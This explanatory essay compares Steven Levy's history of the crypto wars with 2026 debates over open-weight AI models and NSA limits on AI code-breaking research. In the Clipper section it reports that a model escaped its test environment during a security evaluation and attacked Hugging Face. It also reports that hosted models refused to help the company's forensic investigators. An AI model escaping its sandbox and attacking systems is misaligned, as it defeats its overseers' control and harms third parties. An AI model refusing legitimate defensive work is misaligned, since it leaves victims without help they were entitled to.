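# Steven Levy's Crypto and the code-rebels story in debates over open-weight AI

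## Steven Levy's Crypto and the story it tells

Steven Levy's *Crypto* is a popular history of how American academics, programmers and companies broke their government's hold on encryption. Viking published it in January 2001, with the subtitle *How the Code Rebels Beat the Government—Saving Privacy in the Digital Age*. It covers the crypto wars, the US disputes from the 1970s to 2000 over who may research, use and export strong encryption. Levy tells them as a contest in which independent technologists beat the state and turned out to be right. This reading, the code-rebels narrative, now also appears in arguments over artificial intelligence.

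The AI dispute concerns model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it and modify it. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. Users send requests but never hold the weights, so the provider can refuse a request or close an account. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that only open weights make an AI truly the user's property, but that they also remove any gatekeeper who might stop a criminal. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat computing power, data, source code, weights and system prompts (a provider's standing instructions to a model) as separate parts of an AI system, and a developer can release one and withhold the rest.

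A government that wanted to limit such releases might use export control, a rule requiring a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge reach foreign persons. The United States used export control against encryption for decades, which largely explains why people make the comparison.

Levy was a senior editor at *Newsweek* when the book came out, and had already written *Hackers*, a 1980s book about early computer culture. He based *Crypto* on interviews he conducted between 1992 and 2000 and on documents that privacy campaigners had obtained from the government under the Freedom of Information Act. In Linda Castellani's discussion *Steven Levy* (2001) on the WELL, an early online community, he explained that secretive people talked to him partly because he was around for so long and partly because people on all sides had thought an earlier article of his fair. But the ten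 people he singles out for special thanks include no government officials, only inventors, entrepreneurs, activists and one inventor's wife.

### Sharing a secret in public

The central technical problem in the book is an old one, how to share a key privately. In a traditional cipher, the same key encrypts and decrypts the message. Levy's example is the Caesar cipher, which moves each letter three places along the alphabet, so anyone who knows the number three can both encrypt and decrypt messages. Two people therefore need a private way to agree on a key before they can communicate privately, and strangers who have never met don't have one. Larger groups also need many more keys. If every pair in a group of *n* people needs its own key, the group needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 keys, which is 45 for ten people and 1,999,000 for two thousand.

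Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a solution in their 1976 paper "New Directions in Cryptography". In an example with small numbers, Alice and Bob publicly agree on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5. They do all their arithmetic "modulo 23", meaning they divide each result by 23 and keep only the remainder.

1. Alice picks a secret number, 6. She works out 5⁶ = 15,625, which leaves a remainder of 8, and sends Bob the 8.
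2. Bob picks a secret number, 15. He works out 5¹⁵, which leaves 19, and sends Alice the 19.
3. Alice raises Bob's 19 to her secret power: 19⁶ leaves 2.
4. Bob raises Alice's 8 to his secret power: 8¹⁵ also leaves 2.

Alice and Bob both arrive at 2 because each has found, by a different route, the remainder when 5 to the power 6 × 15 is divided by 23. An eavesdropper has heard 23, 5, 8 and 19. To get the 2, she would want one of the secrets, which means finding which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8. Mathematicians call this the discrete logarithm problem. With a prime as small as 23, she can try all the possibilities in a minute or two. Real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, where trying the powers one by one is hopeless. Alice and Bob use the shared number as the key to an ordinary cipher, which encrypts their messages.

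The same paper set out the broader idea of public-key cryptography, in which a person publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret, so that strangers can communicate securely. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, found a practical version, named RSA after their initials. The receiver picks two enormous prime numbers, multiplies them and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message by a fixed formula, but unscrambling it requires knowing the two primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but working back from the product to the primes is extremely hard if the numbers are large enough. RSA can also be used to sign documents. The owner transforms a document with the secret key, and anyone can check the result with the public one.

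### The plot, and who wins it

Levy centers the story on Diffie, a long-haired loner who set out in the early 1970s to learn about cryptography, when almost all the work in the field was done inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codemaking and eavesdropping agency. After the two breakthroughs, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found a company, RSA Data Security, and Jim Bidzos, who later runs it, spends years trying to sell encryption to software makers. The cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers with strong libertarian leanings, set out to build privacy tools that no government could switch off. Phil Zimmermann releases PGP, an encryption program for ordinary people. The Clinton administration proposes the Clipper chip, which would have kept copies of users' keys for government access, but fails to win enough support for it. In January 2000 the administration lifts most of the export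 restrictions.

This is a story of rebels winning mostly because of how Levy casts the two sides. In the preface he sets "nobodies", by which he means hackers, academics and policy wonks, against "spies, and generals, and presidents", and adds, "Guess who won." Near the end of the last chapter, Bidzos walks on stage at his company's 2000 conference and offers champagne to the panellists from the NSA and the Justice Department. The standfirst of Levy's 1993 *Wired* article, *Crypto Rebels*, had already pitted "the FBIs, NSAs, and Equifaxes of the world" against cypherpunks, civil libertarians and "millionaire hackers". The enemies then included a private company, the credit bureau Equifax, but the book's subtitle names only the government. That narrowing matters for what later critics said.

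The last chapter is less triumphant than the subtitle. Levy writes at length about Julf Helsingius, who ran a service in Finland that stripped the names from e-mail. The Church of Scientology wanted to identify one of his users, the Finnish police arrived with a court order, and Helsingius handed over the user's address. After a Finnish judge refused to give e-mail the same protection as paper mail, he shut the service down in August 1996. Levy also covers David Chaum, the inventor of anonymous digital cash, whose company went bankrupt in 1998. Levy told the WELL that he chose these episodes to show that cryptography was no panacea and that "crypto anarchy", the cypherpunks' hoped-for world beyond the reach of governments, was not imminent.

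Business also plays a much larger part in the story than the word "rebels" suggests. In the publisher's blurb for Levy's *Crypto*, the rebels team up "with corporate interests". When Bickford and Levy (2001), in *Steven Levy*, argued over whether the book gave companies too much room, Levy answered that encryption nobody could sell had little chance of becoming ubiquitous. Bickford reread parts of the book and came to agree. Mike Godwin, a former lawyer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital civil-liberties group), went further in the same thread. He suggested that the government would probably still have given way without the cypherpunks, but might have "hung tough" without pressure from industry. He allowed that this thought experiment has a different result if Zimmermann counts as a cypherpunk. Even so, Godwin, a friendly and well-informed reader, concluded from the book itself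 that the rebels may not have been decisive.

### The people who got there first

In the epilogue, Levy goes back to 1969 and credits the invention of public-key cryptography to James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. Officials there faced the same problem of managing huge numbers of keys. Ellis found an old paper on a wartime Bell Telephone project in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only noise, and the sender needs no secret. Ellis saw that the method worked because the receiver took part in the scrambling. He proved that a digital version could exist, but he did not find the mathematical functions it needed. GCHQ's chief mathematician spent months on the draft and wrote just before Christmas, "Unfortunately, I can't see anything wrong with this."

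Clifford Cocks heard the puzzle in late 1973, two months into his job, and solved it the same evening. He did it in his head because the rules forbade him to write down anything about work at home. His answer was essentially RSA. His friend Malcolm Williamson then tried to prove the idea wrong and devised a key exchange instead. Williamson's refined version, almost exactly Diffie and Hellman's, is dated August 1976, some months after their first paper. Levy leaves open whether their work prompted Williamson to write it up. According to *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention.

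GCHQ made little use of the work. Generating a key took minutes on expensive machines, and Williamson feared that such tidy mathematics might hide a "magic screw" that some graduate student would one day loosen. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks defends the decision, saying the method did cost too much at the time. Bruce Schneier is harsher in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*. He accepts that the agency had the mathematics first but thinks it never understood that the mathematics could be used to exchange keys and sign documents. GCHQ kept the work secret on principle. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis explained that most scientists want to publish first, whereas cryptography is most valuable when possible adversaries know as little as possible about it. GCHQ released the papers in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

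Three state employees had the essentials before the outsiders did, which undercuts the simplest moral, that the outsiders out-thought the state. The outsiders' contribution was to publish, and many other people then built signatures, certificates, digital cash and an industry on their work. Levy draws that conclusion himself and blames the "timidity and isolation" of the closed world, though he also gives Williamson space to argue that an agency guarding life-and-death secrets with ciphers that already work has good reason not to gamble on a new one. GCHQ kept Cocks's paper secret for twenty-four years, but the idea in it stayed secret for less than four, because other people thought of it independently. No one has shown that it was leaked.

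Levy ends the book in a Cheltenham pub in 1982, where Ellis, still bound to silence, tells Diffie, "You did more with it than we did." It is a lovely ending, though perhaps a little too neat. Ellis wrote a classified memo about the meeting, which Patrick Bomgardner describes in *Non-Secret Encryption*, written for the NSA's history centre. In Bomgardner's summary, Ellis was pleased to have learned something while giving away practically nothing, and the line Levy quotes does not appear. Ellis may still have said it, since he had every reason to leave it out of a memo to his superiors.

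### How readers took it

Early reviewers largely accepted that the code rebels had beaten the government. Robert Bruen, in *Crypto* (2001), a review for the IEEE's security newsletter *Cipher*, wrote that the government "gave in, as it should have in the first place", and worried only "a little" about the rebels becoming folk heroes. Salon's *Crypto for the people* agreed that they had won but questioned what the victory had achieved. The cypherpunks had promised an end to tax collection and perhaps to the nation-state, but on Salon's account the result was a safe way to type a credit card number into Amazon. The reviewer's main complaint was that Levy never tested whether the cypherpunks' aims would make anyone freer.

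Newspapers were already reporting in February 2001 that Osama bin Laden's followers used encryption. Levy told the WELL that he had long expected the real test of the new policy to come when "truly bad guys" took up the tools. He also described the fight more exactly than the book's subtitle does. He said officials wanted to stop strong encryption from "becoming standard", though they never believed they could eliminate it, because a criminal will often misuse or skip software that he has to find, install and persuade his friends to use.

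After the attacks of 11 September, two reviewers questioned the book's subtitle. Jim Bovard (2002), in *Book Review ~ How the Code Rebels Beat the Government*, written for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, said that it now "seems ironic" beside the USA Patriot Act, which greatly widened government surveillance. He faulted Levy for implying that the wins of the 1990s were final, and pointed out that the FBI could install software to record a suspect's keystrokes instead of breaking the encryption. Robert Wilfred Franson, in *Crypto* (2004), found the subtitle "a bit light-hearted" but credited Levy with trying to be even-handed about national security.

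### What was won

Press reports in 2013 that the NSA had been quietly subverting encryption across the internet raised a stronger doubt. The blogger Dr. Drang, who admired Levy's book, went back to it that week and wrote in a post titled *Crypto* (2013) that its celebratory mood "may have been premature". On this view, winning the right to use strong encryption did not guarantee that the rebels got it.

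Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, has made the most developed version of the case, and hers does not depend on sabotage. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, a keynote to the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, Whittaker (2024) told security researchers that they could not "rinse and repeat" the tactics of the crypto wars. She grants that freeing encryption was a win, and that a world running on a government-approved cipher with a back door would have been worse. But she argues that the campaigners confused encryption with privacy and treated the state as the only threat to it. In 1997 the Clinton administration endorsed advertising as the way to pay for the commercial internet and put no limits on how companies watched their users. Two years later it freed encryption, which let companies decide where to use it and for whose benefit.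 They quickly protected card payments, which they needed, but the big e-mail providers left PGP-style private messaging out of their standard service.

Whittaker illustrates the harm with the case of Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who went to prison after helping her daughter end a pregnancy. The evidence included unencrypted Facebook messages that Meta had turned over to the police. Whittaker suspects that the security services gave up their fight against encryption because they could see that companies would soon hold the data anyway, but she says she has no hard proof of this. She also argues that the settlement of the 1990s helped decide who would lead AI, because the firms that grew rich on surveillance advertising ended up with the data and computing power that modern AI needs.

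Very little of this contradicts Levy on the facts. The disagreement is about what counts as winning, and Levy's own test from the WELL is useful here. If the state's aim was to stop strong encryption from becoming standard, it clearly lost in web browsers and online shops. It did much better in personal e-mail, with little effort. The rebels won a real victory, but a much smaller one than "saving privacy".

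### The book in the AI debate

Levy's own page for *Crypto* calls it "the founding document of a revolution", but people debating open-weight AI mostly mention its episodes without naming the book. An exception is the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who cites it in passing as the popular account of the crypto wars in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He argues there that a court case prominent in the book helps AI developers less than they suppose.

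Others take the history from other sources. *America Should Out-Open China*, from the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, uses the Clipper chip as a lesson in favour of open weights and never mentions Levy. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) treats the failed export controls as a precedent for AI, and for this it cites *Privacy on the Line*, a policy history that Diffie himself wrote with Susan Landau. Whittaker does not list Levy among her selected sources. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in support of open models, opens with a different group of rebels, the open-source programmers of the 1980s.

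## NSA review of research and the Clipper chip

### The 1977 letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Diffie and Hellman's paper the year before. Meyer warned that US export law treated cryptography as a weapon. He said members who published papers on it, or presented them at international meetings, might be breaking the law if they didn't have a government licence. He gave only a home address, but he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had written on his own initiative.

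Hellman, at Stanford, took legal advice and went ahead. At a Cornell symposium that October, he presented two of his students' papers himself while they stood beside him, because Stanford's lawyer thought a tenured professor was better placed to survive a court case. At MIT, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman were more cautious. They had offered to mail their RSA paper to anyone who asked, and thousands had asked, but they held the copies back for some months while the university worked out whether sending them was legal. Levy tells both stories in *Crypto*, so even his account shows some of the rebels pausing when they first came under pressure.

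Hellman later described the NSA's reaction to the new research as "apoplectic". According to Foley's *Regulating Contested Reality* (2019), the academics decided that their problem was political and that no technical argument would solve it, so they went to the press, where they won wide support on free-speech grounds. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, responded with a public speech, which was unheard of for the agency. He said that other people worried that the government had too much power over outside cryptographers, but "my concern is that the government has too little".

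Inman had a point about the law. In atomic energy, the government claimed that sensitive information was "born classified", secret from the moment anyone thought of it, whoever they worked for. According to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000), officials wanted the same control over cryptography but never got it. By 1980 the Justice Department had concluded that applying the arms export rules to publications was unconstitutional. The NSA then hoped that a study group set up by the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research. The group had more than twenty members from government, industry and universities, and all but one agreed on something much weaker. Authors could choose to send their papers to the NSA for its opinion before publication. By 1982 the agency had received twenty-five papers, without mishap.

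Diffie and Landau call the government's effort "a dramatic failure". Foley thinks the NSA did better once it gave up on censorship and cooperated. These judgments are compatible, because the agency lost any power to forbid publication but saw some of the work early. The loss of that power fits the code-rebels narrative, but the early access mostly doesn't. Most of the academics involved were content with the compromise.

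### The NSA and the AI laboratories

Almost fifty years later, the NSA is again trying to influence outside research on cryptography. On 6 December 2026, Reuters reported that the agency was considering new rules for AI companies (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). People in the industry might need government security clearances to do sensitive cryptographic work. The NSA might also require companies to show it any significant code-breaking result first, and to limit what commercial users could do with AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters' two anonymous sources left unclear whether these would be formal requirements and who would enforce them, but they said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's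 secret scramble to slow down AI*, is less sure that all three complied.

In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The findings do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics and the government wants everyone to adopt quickly. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and are keeping their methods secret.

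Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects the NSA's plan to fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans cannot.

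Soghoian is probably right that a monopoly on this knowledge won't last. Two companies found these weaknesses independently within months of each other, just as Diffie and Hellman independently found what GCHQ had kept secret. But even temporary secrecy can be useful. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, so even a year's delay before attackers learn the methods would protect a good deal of traffic.

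That argument supports withholding results much more than it supports stopping the research, because a laboratory that stops looking cannot warn anyone about the next weakness. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only ninety days behind. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues for continued testing, and the companies' statement cites her view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) likewise defends open research combined with responsible disclosure. The best reason for a pause is that it leaves fewer results to steal. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories'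 work.

It is also debatable whether the NSA is the right body to get a first look, since it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian's complaint that outsiders can never tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge there. In this case the agency did act as a shield when it issued a public warning on 2 December, sooner than even the companies had expected.

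The researchers of 1977 took their dispute to the newspapers, while the laboratories of 2026 took their findings to the government, partly because the work was different. Diffie and Hellman had designed a way to protect information, and publishing the design let everybody use it. The laboratories have found ways to break protections already in use, and security researchers commonly give the owner of a broken product time to fix it before they publish.

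The NSA also had more leverage in 2026 than it did under Inman, who faced scattered academics who needed little equipment and had the press on their side. In 2026 it could halt much of the leading American work by talking to three companies. Training the strongest models has become a chokepoint, a step that a government can regulate because few actors control it. The laboratories stopped work, but they also publicly objected to slowing research, and Reuters' sources describe frustrated researchers.

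The voluntary review of the 1980s is a fair but limited precedent for a first look. An author who disliked the NSA's opinion could still publish, whereas a clearance requirement would determine who may do the work at all. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could have their own discoveries classified and be forbidden to read them.

### How Clipper was meant to work

By the 1990s academics were free to publish, and the NSA now worried that companies were starting to build encryption into ordinary products. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called key escrow, in which the government or its agents hold copies of decryption keys and release them under legal authority. The first product was the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a strong cipher that the NSA had designed in secret. Vice President Al Gore liked key escrow because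 it seemed to avoid the usual trade-off between privacy and policing.

A tapped call would have gone like this:

1. At manufacture, each chip receives a serial number and a permanent key of its own. Officials split a copy of that key into two parts. One goes to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the other to an office of the Treasury.
2. When two people make a secure call, their telephones agree on a fresh key for that call, and the chips encrypt the conversation with it.
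3. Each chip also transmits a short block of data. This contains the chip's serial number and the key for the call, which the chip has encrypted with its own permanent key.
4. Police with a court order record the call, extract the serial number and take it to the two agencies.
5. Each agency hands over its part. The police combine the parts into the chip's permanent key, use that to recover the key for the call, and listen.

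Each key was split into two parts, held by different agencies. Suppose the key is 1011. Officials choose a random first part, say 0110, and compare it with the key digit by digit, writing 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ. This gives the second part, 1101. Comparing the two parts in the same way gives back 1011. Either part alone is a random string that reveals nothing about the key, whereas half of the key would reveal half its digits. A corrupt official in one agency therefore could not recover a key without an accomplice in the other.

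This did not reassure people who distrusted the government as a whole. Critics also objected that outsiders could not check a secret cipher for hidden weaknesses, and that a central store of keys would be a major target for thieves. Hellman called the plan "an unworkable proposal thrown together much too rapidly". In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that could let people use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

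### Why it failed

The government adopted the standard, but Diffie and Landau write that it "found few takers". No law required anyone to buy Clipper, although the FBI had wanted to ban encryption that the police could not read. Buyers could choose a product for which the US government held no spare key, and this was an easy choice for foreign companies and governments.

In July 1996 the administration tried again, announcing a version in which trusted private firms would hold the keys. It began to talk of "key recovery", which it promoted as useful because customers sometimes lose their keys. It offered to let companies export somewhat stronger encryption if they promised to build key recovery into later products. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed an alliance to work on key recovery, and membership grew past fifty.

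Such a system could work across borders only if other governments joined, and most declined. France supported it, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil-liberties grounds, and Britain became less supportive after Labour took office in 1997. That May the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow. In October the European Commission rejected it outright, arguing that people who feared monitoring might stay offline. The American policy faded away around the end of the year.

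Sources disagree about who deserves credit for defeating the Clipper chip. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes a broad coalition of companies, privacy groups and technical experts, and calls Blaze's discovery "the final death blow". It quotes Levy, and one of its chapter titles, "How the Crypto Warriors Were Proven Right", reflects the code-rebels narrative. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin asked eleven people who had been involved, including officials, activists, a lobbyist and the NSA's former general counsel. Nearly all of them credited industry, and above all its argument that foreigners would not buy American products with key escrow.

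The interviewees gave the activists' best-known efforts little credit. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's committee on encryption, remembered Zimmermann's PGP, which was too hard for most people to use, as "background noise". He also said that briefings to the president never described the court cases over encryption code as relevant to key escrow. None of the interviewees thought the flaw Blaze found had decided the matter, and Jarvis and Martin note that the policy lasted about three more years.

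Only Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed. He thought that court rulings and public anger had brought the policy "to its knees" and that industry had mattered little. Jarvis and Martin doubt that George could see the lobbying from inside the agency. Their own sample is also open to doubt, since they asked for 55 interviews and got eleven, more than twenty years after the events. Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security credits the industry's lobbyists, but he had set them to work himself. Still, McConnell and Dorothy Denning, the computer scientist who was Clipper's most prominent academic supporter, both gave industry the largest role, and neither had an obvious reason to flatter Microsoft.

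Some of the disagreement is about whether the chip or the policy failed, and when. The Clipper chip was a commercial failure by 1994, and Blaze's finding may well have ended it. The key escrow policy, whose end Jarvis and Martin set out to explain, lasted until 1997. Distinguishing the chip from the policy also helps reconcile Foley's account, in which industry leaders supported Clipper, with Jarvis and Martin's, in which they led the opposition. Some firms did agree to make or sell compatible products, and many later joined the key-recovery alliance. Companies mainly wanted permission to export, and a fair number were willing to accept key escrow to get it. Bidzos joined the alliance but kept attacking the policy in the *New York Times*.

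The commercial and privacy explanations for Clipper's failure overlap. Foreign customers were going to refuse escrowed products because a foreign power could read their messages, which was also the activists' objection. Jarvis and Martin rate technical criticism as a minor cause. That seems right for particular flaws, such as the one Blaze found, but not for the central defect, that somebody else has your key. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, told them that privacy groups could not have won without Silicon Valley, but that the two usually win when they work together. Baker also thought that "nobody looked too closely" at industry's claim about lost sales. Perhaps Turkish courts could have controlled the keys for products sold in Turkey, but no company had any reason to find out.

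Mike Godwin guessed in 2001 that the government might have held out if industry had not pressed it, and the interviews support him. In 2026, a pause in code-breaking research would not obviously lose the AI laboratories any customers, so industry pressure, which did most to defeat key escrow, is weaker this time. Companies still object to controls. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that both industry and independent experts insist controls would damage national security. Clearance rules that shut out foreign staff would give the laboratories a stronger commercial reason to fight.

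### Clipper in the argument over open weights

Coin Center argues that the Clipper chip would have weakened security only for law-abiding people, because criminals and hostile states would never have chosen encryption that the government could unlock. It calls rules that restrict defenders and leave attackers alone "friendly fire".

Coin Center's modern example is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the company in July 2026. According to Coin Center, the attack came from a model that had escaped its isolated test environment during a security evaluation. Hugging Face's investigators first tried leading hosted models, but these refused to process the attacker's commands and code. The investigators finished the work with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they ran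 on their own machines.

The comparison with Clipper is weaker than it looks, because only Clipper put its own users at risk. A bank that bought Clipper telephones would have made its own calls less secure to help the police investigate other people. A hosted model's refusal to write attack code is meant to protect the people the code would have been used against, and it leaves the user's own secrets as safe as before.

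Yet at Hugging Face the refusals obstructed the victim, the sort of party they are supposed to protect. Forensic work and attack work involve much the same material, so a model given only a malicious script cannot easily distinguish a defender from an attacker. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that the capabilities that help defenders find weaknesses also help attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, and these could similarly obstruct a bank that wants to test its own systems.

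Providers could reduce the problem by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing refusals for them. But by running GLM 5.2 itself, Hugging Face also kept the stolen credentials and attack data inside the company, which vetted access to a hosted model would not have allowed. Coin Center is right that attackers will not choose a restricted tool. In the 1990s they could get strong encryption elsewhere. Today refusals hinder them only while the best hosted models are ahead of the ones they can download.

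In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein, who works with activists at the Human Rights Foundation, begins with privacy. Gladstein imagines a dissident using AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses a hosted model, the company can read her requests, a government can demand them, and a spy or rogue employee can steal them. Hosted services also often require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes many people under authoritarian rule. She avoids these problems if she runs an open-weight model on her own computer.

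The parallel with Clipper is much closer here, and in one respect a hosted model is worse. Under key escrow, the police needed a recording of the call, a court order and the cooperation of two agencies to hear anything. A company that hosts a model may already have the whole conversation in readable form. The dissident faces the same problem that foreign buyers saw in Clipper, which is that a government can pressure a third party with access. A provider could promise to keep no records, but she would have to trust that promise.

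The argument shows only that people need some capable model they can run privately, not that every leading model's weights should be released. The same privacy also protects someone planning a crime, as Coin Center accepts. The argument also depends on hardware. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the personal agents activists need, so a dissident with only a phone has to choose between a weak private model and a strong one run by a company that can read their messages.

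## Published code, PGP and whether model weights are speech

### How PGP got out

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner in Boulder, Colorado, wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") for people much like Gladstein's dissident. He wanted activists to have encryption that ran on their own computers. In 1991 he learned of a clause in a US Senate crime bill stating that makers of communications equipment should ensure the government could obtain the plain text of messages. The clause had no binding force and never became law, but Zimmermann rushed to release PGP before anyone could ban it.

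Zimmermann gave PGP away that June, along with its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. A compiler turns source code into object code, the form a computer runs. In *Crypto*, Levy tells how a friend of Zimmermann's drove around the San Francisco area with a laptop, uploading copies from pay phones and moving on after a few minutes. The friend meant to reach only American systems, but people abroad soon had copies too. Volunteers in the Netherlands and New Zealand released the next major version, which Americans then imported.

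In February 1993 two customs investigators came to ask Zimmermann how PGP had left the country. Strong encryption needed an export licence, and he had none. Federal prosecutors in San Jose, California, spent nearly three years considering whether to charge him, and a central question was whether putting a program online, where foreigners could download it, counted as exporting it. In January 1996 they announced that they would not bring charges, and gave no reasons. The release of PGP is probably the best-known act of defiance in the crypto wars, but no court ever ruled on whether Zimmermann had a right to publish it.

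While the investigation was still open, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, printed in a typeface that scanners could read. American law strongly protects books, and officials did not stop this one from going abroad. A foreign reader could scan the pages, correct the errors and compile a working program. In 1997 volunteers in Europe did this with a later version, which filled more than 6,000 printed pages. Over seventy people spent more than a thousand hours on it.

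### Four hundred million pages

Could someone do the same with an AI model? Take a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), and store each in one byte.

1. The file is one trillion bytes long.
2. Writing each byte as two characters takes two trillion characters.
3. At 5,000 characters a page, they fill 400 million pages.

A trillion-byte file of model weights, printed on both sides of ordinary paper, would make a stack about 20 kilometres high. Scanning it at the PGP volunteers' pace would take about 67 million hours. Even a small model of eight billion parameters would need 3.2 million pages. Yet the trillion-byte file would download in about 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second.

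The practical lesson of PGP applies to open weights even if nobody prints them in a book. Once thousands of people have copies, nobody can recall them. The legal lesson applies much less well. The PGP book supported the argument that code is speech because a programmer could read it and learn how the program worked, but nobody could learn much from a page of weights. The length of the weights isn't the problem, since a very long encyclopedia is still speech. People can read the source code used to train and run a model, though, and much of it would fit in an ordinary book.

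### Bernstein, and what became of the ruling

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, went to court over whether code is speech. He had written a program called Snuffle, which turned a hash function (a routine that reduces a file to a short fingerprint) into a cipher. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, the department told him that he needed a licence for both the source code and the academic paper that explained the method.

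Bernstein sued in 1995, and the district court ruled for him the next year. It held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, as mathematical or musical notation is. It also found the licence requirement to be a prior restraint, a government bar imposed before publication, which US courts rarely allow. According to Rozenshtein, the judge even counted object code as protected language, reasoning that it still contained the text of the source program.

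In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one, but on narrower grounds. The majority noted that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and test them, and gave the code to colleagues to review. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool". The majority expressed no opinion on object code, because it had no evidence of how people used such code to express anything. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study by two researchers who favour restricting dangerous models, mistakenly write that the court denied object code the status of speech.

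The ruling lasted less than five months. That September the court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel of judges and withdrew the opinion. Accounts of how the case ended differ. Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein, while Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it. The Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey and its neighbours, wrote in an opinion on gun files that the rehearing was "withdrawn as moot". That opinion is attached to Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026).

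The government rewrote the export rules in January 2000, which removed much of what the judges were going to rehear in Bernstein's case. The case went back to the district court, where Bernstein challenged the new rules. In October 2003 the judge dismissed his suit after the government said it would not enforce the parts he objected to. The judge told him he could return if the government made a concrete threat. Bernstein got to publish, but the opinion people quote for "code is speech" is not binding on any court, though judges still find its reasoning useful.

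### Two later cases

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use scores. The judges did not require evidence of how programmers used Junger's code. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional, and told it to apply intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a restriction survives if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens no more speech than necessary.

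Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate with one another through code, and treated both source code and object code as speech in that setting. It still upheld the ban on distributing the program, reasoning that Congress had restricted what the code did when a computer ran it, and that this function was not speech. That makes *Corley* an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to publish weights.

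### Are weights more like a program or a publication?

In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, led a comment to the US government on open-weight models. Relying on the cases about source code, they warned that courts might find export controls on publishing weights unconstitutional, and that such controls could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

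The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, drew a similar parallel in June 2026, after the government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's hosted models. It argued that people need access to the best tools to express themselves, and that export controls without clear standards are easy to abuse. But the EFF was defending access to hosted models, so someone could accept its whole argument and still think that a developer has no right to publish the weights.

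Rozenshtein rejects the parallel for weights. He argues that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. He compares a few lines of source code for a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't interpret the weights. He also borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, in which taking a padlock apart may be the best way to learn how it works. That doesn't make the padlock speech, because by the same reasoning almost every object would be speech about itself.

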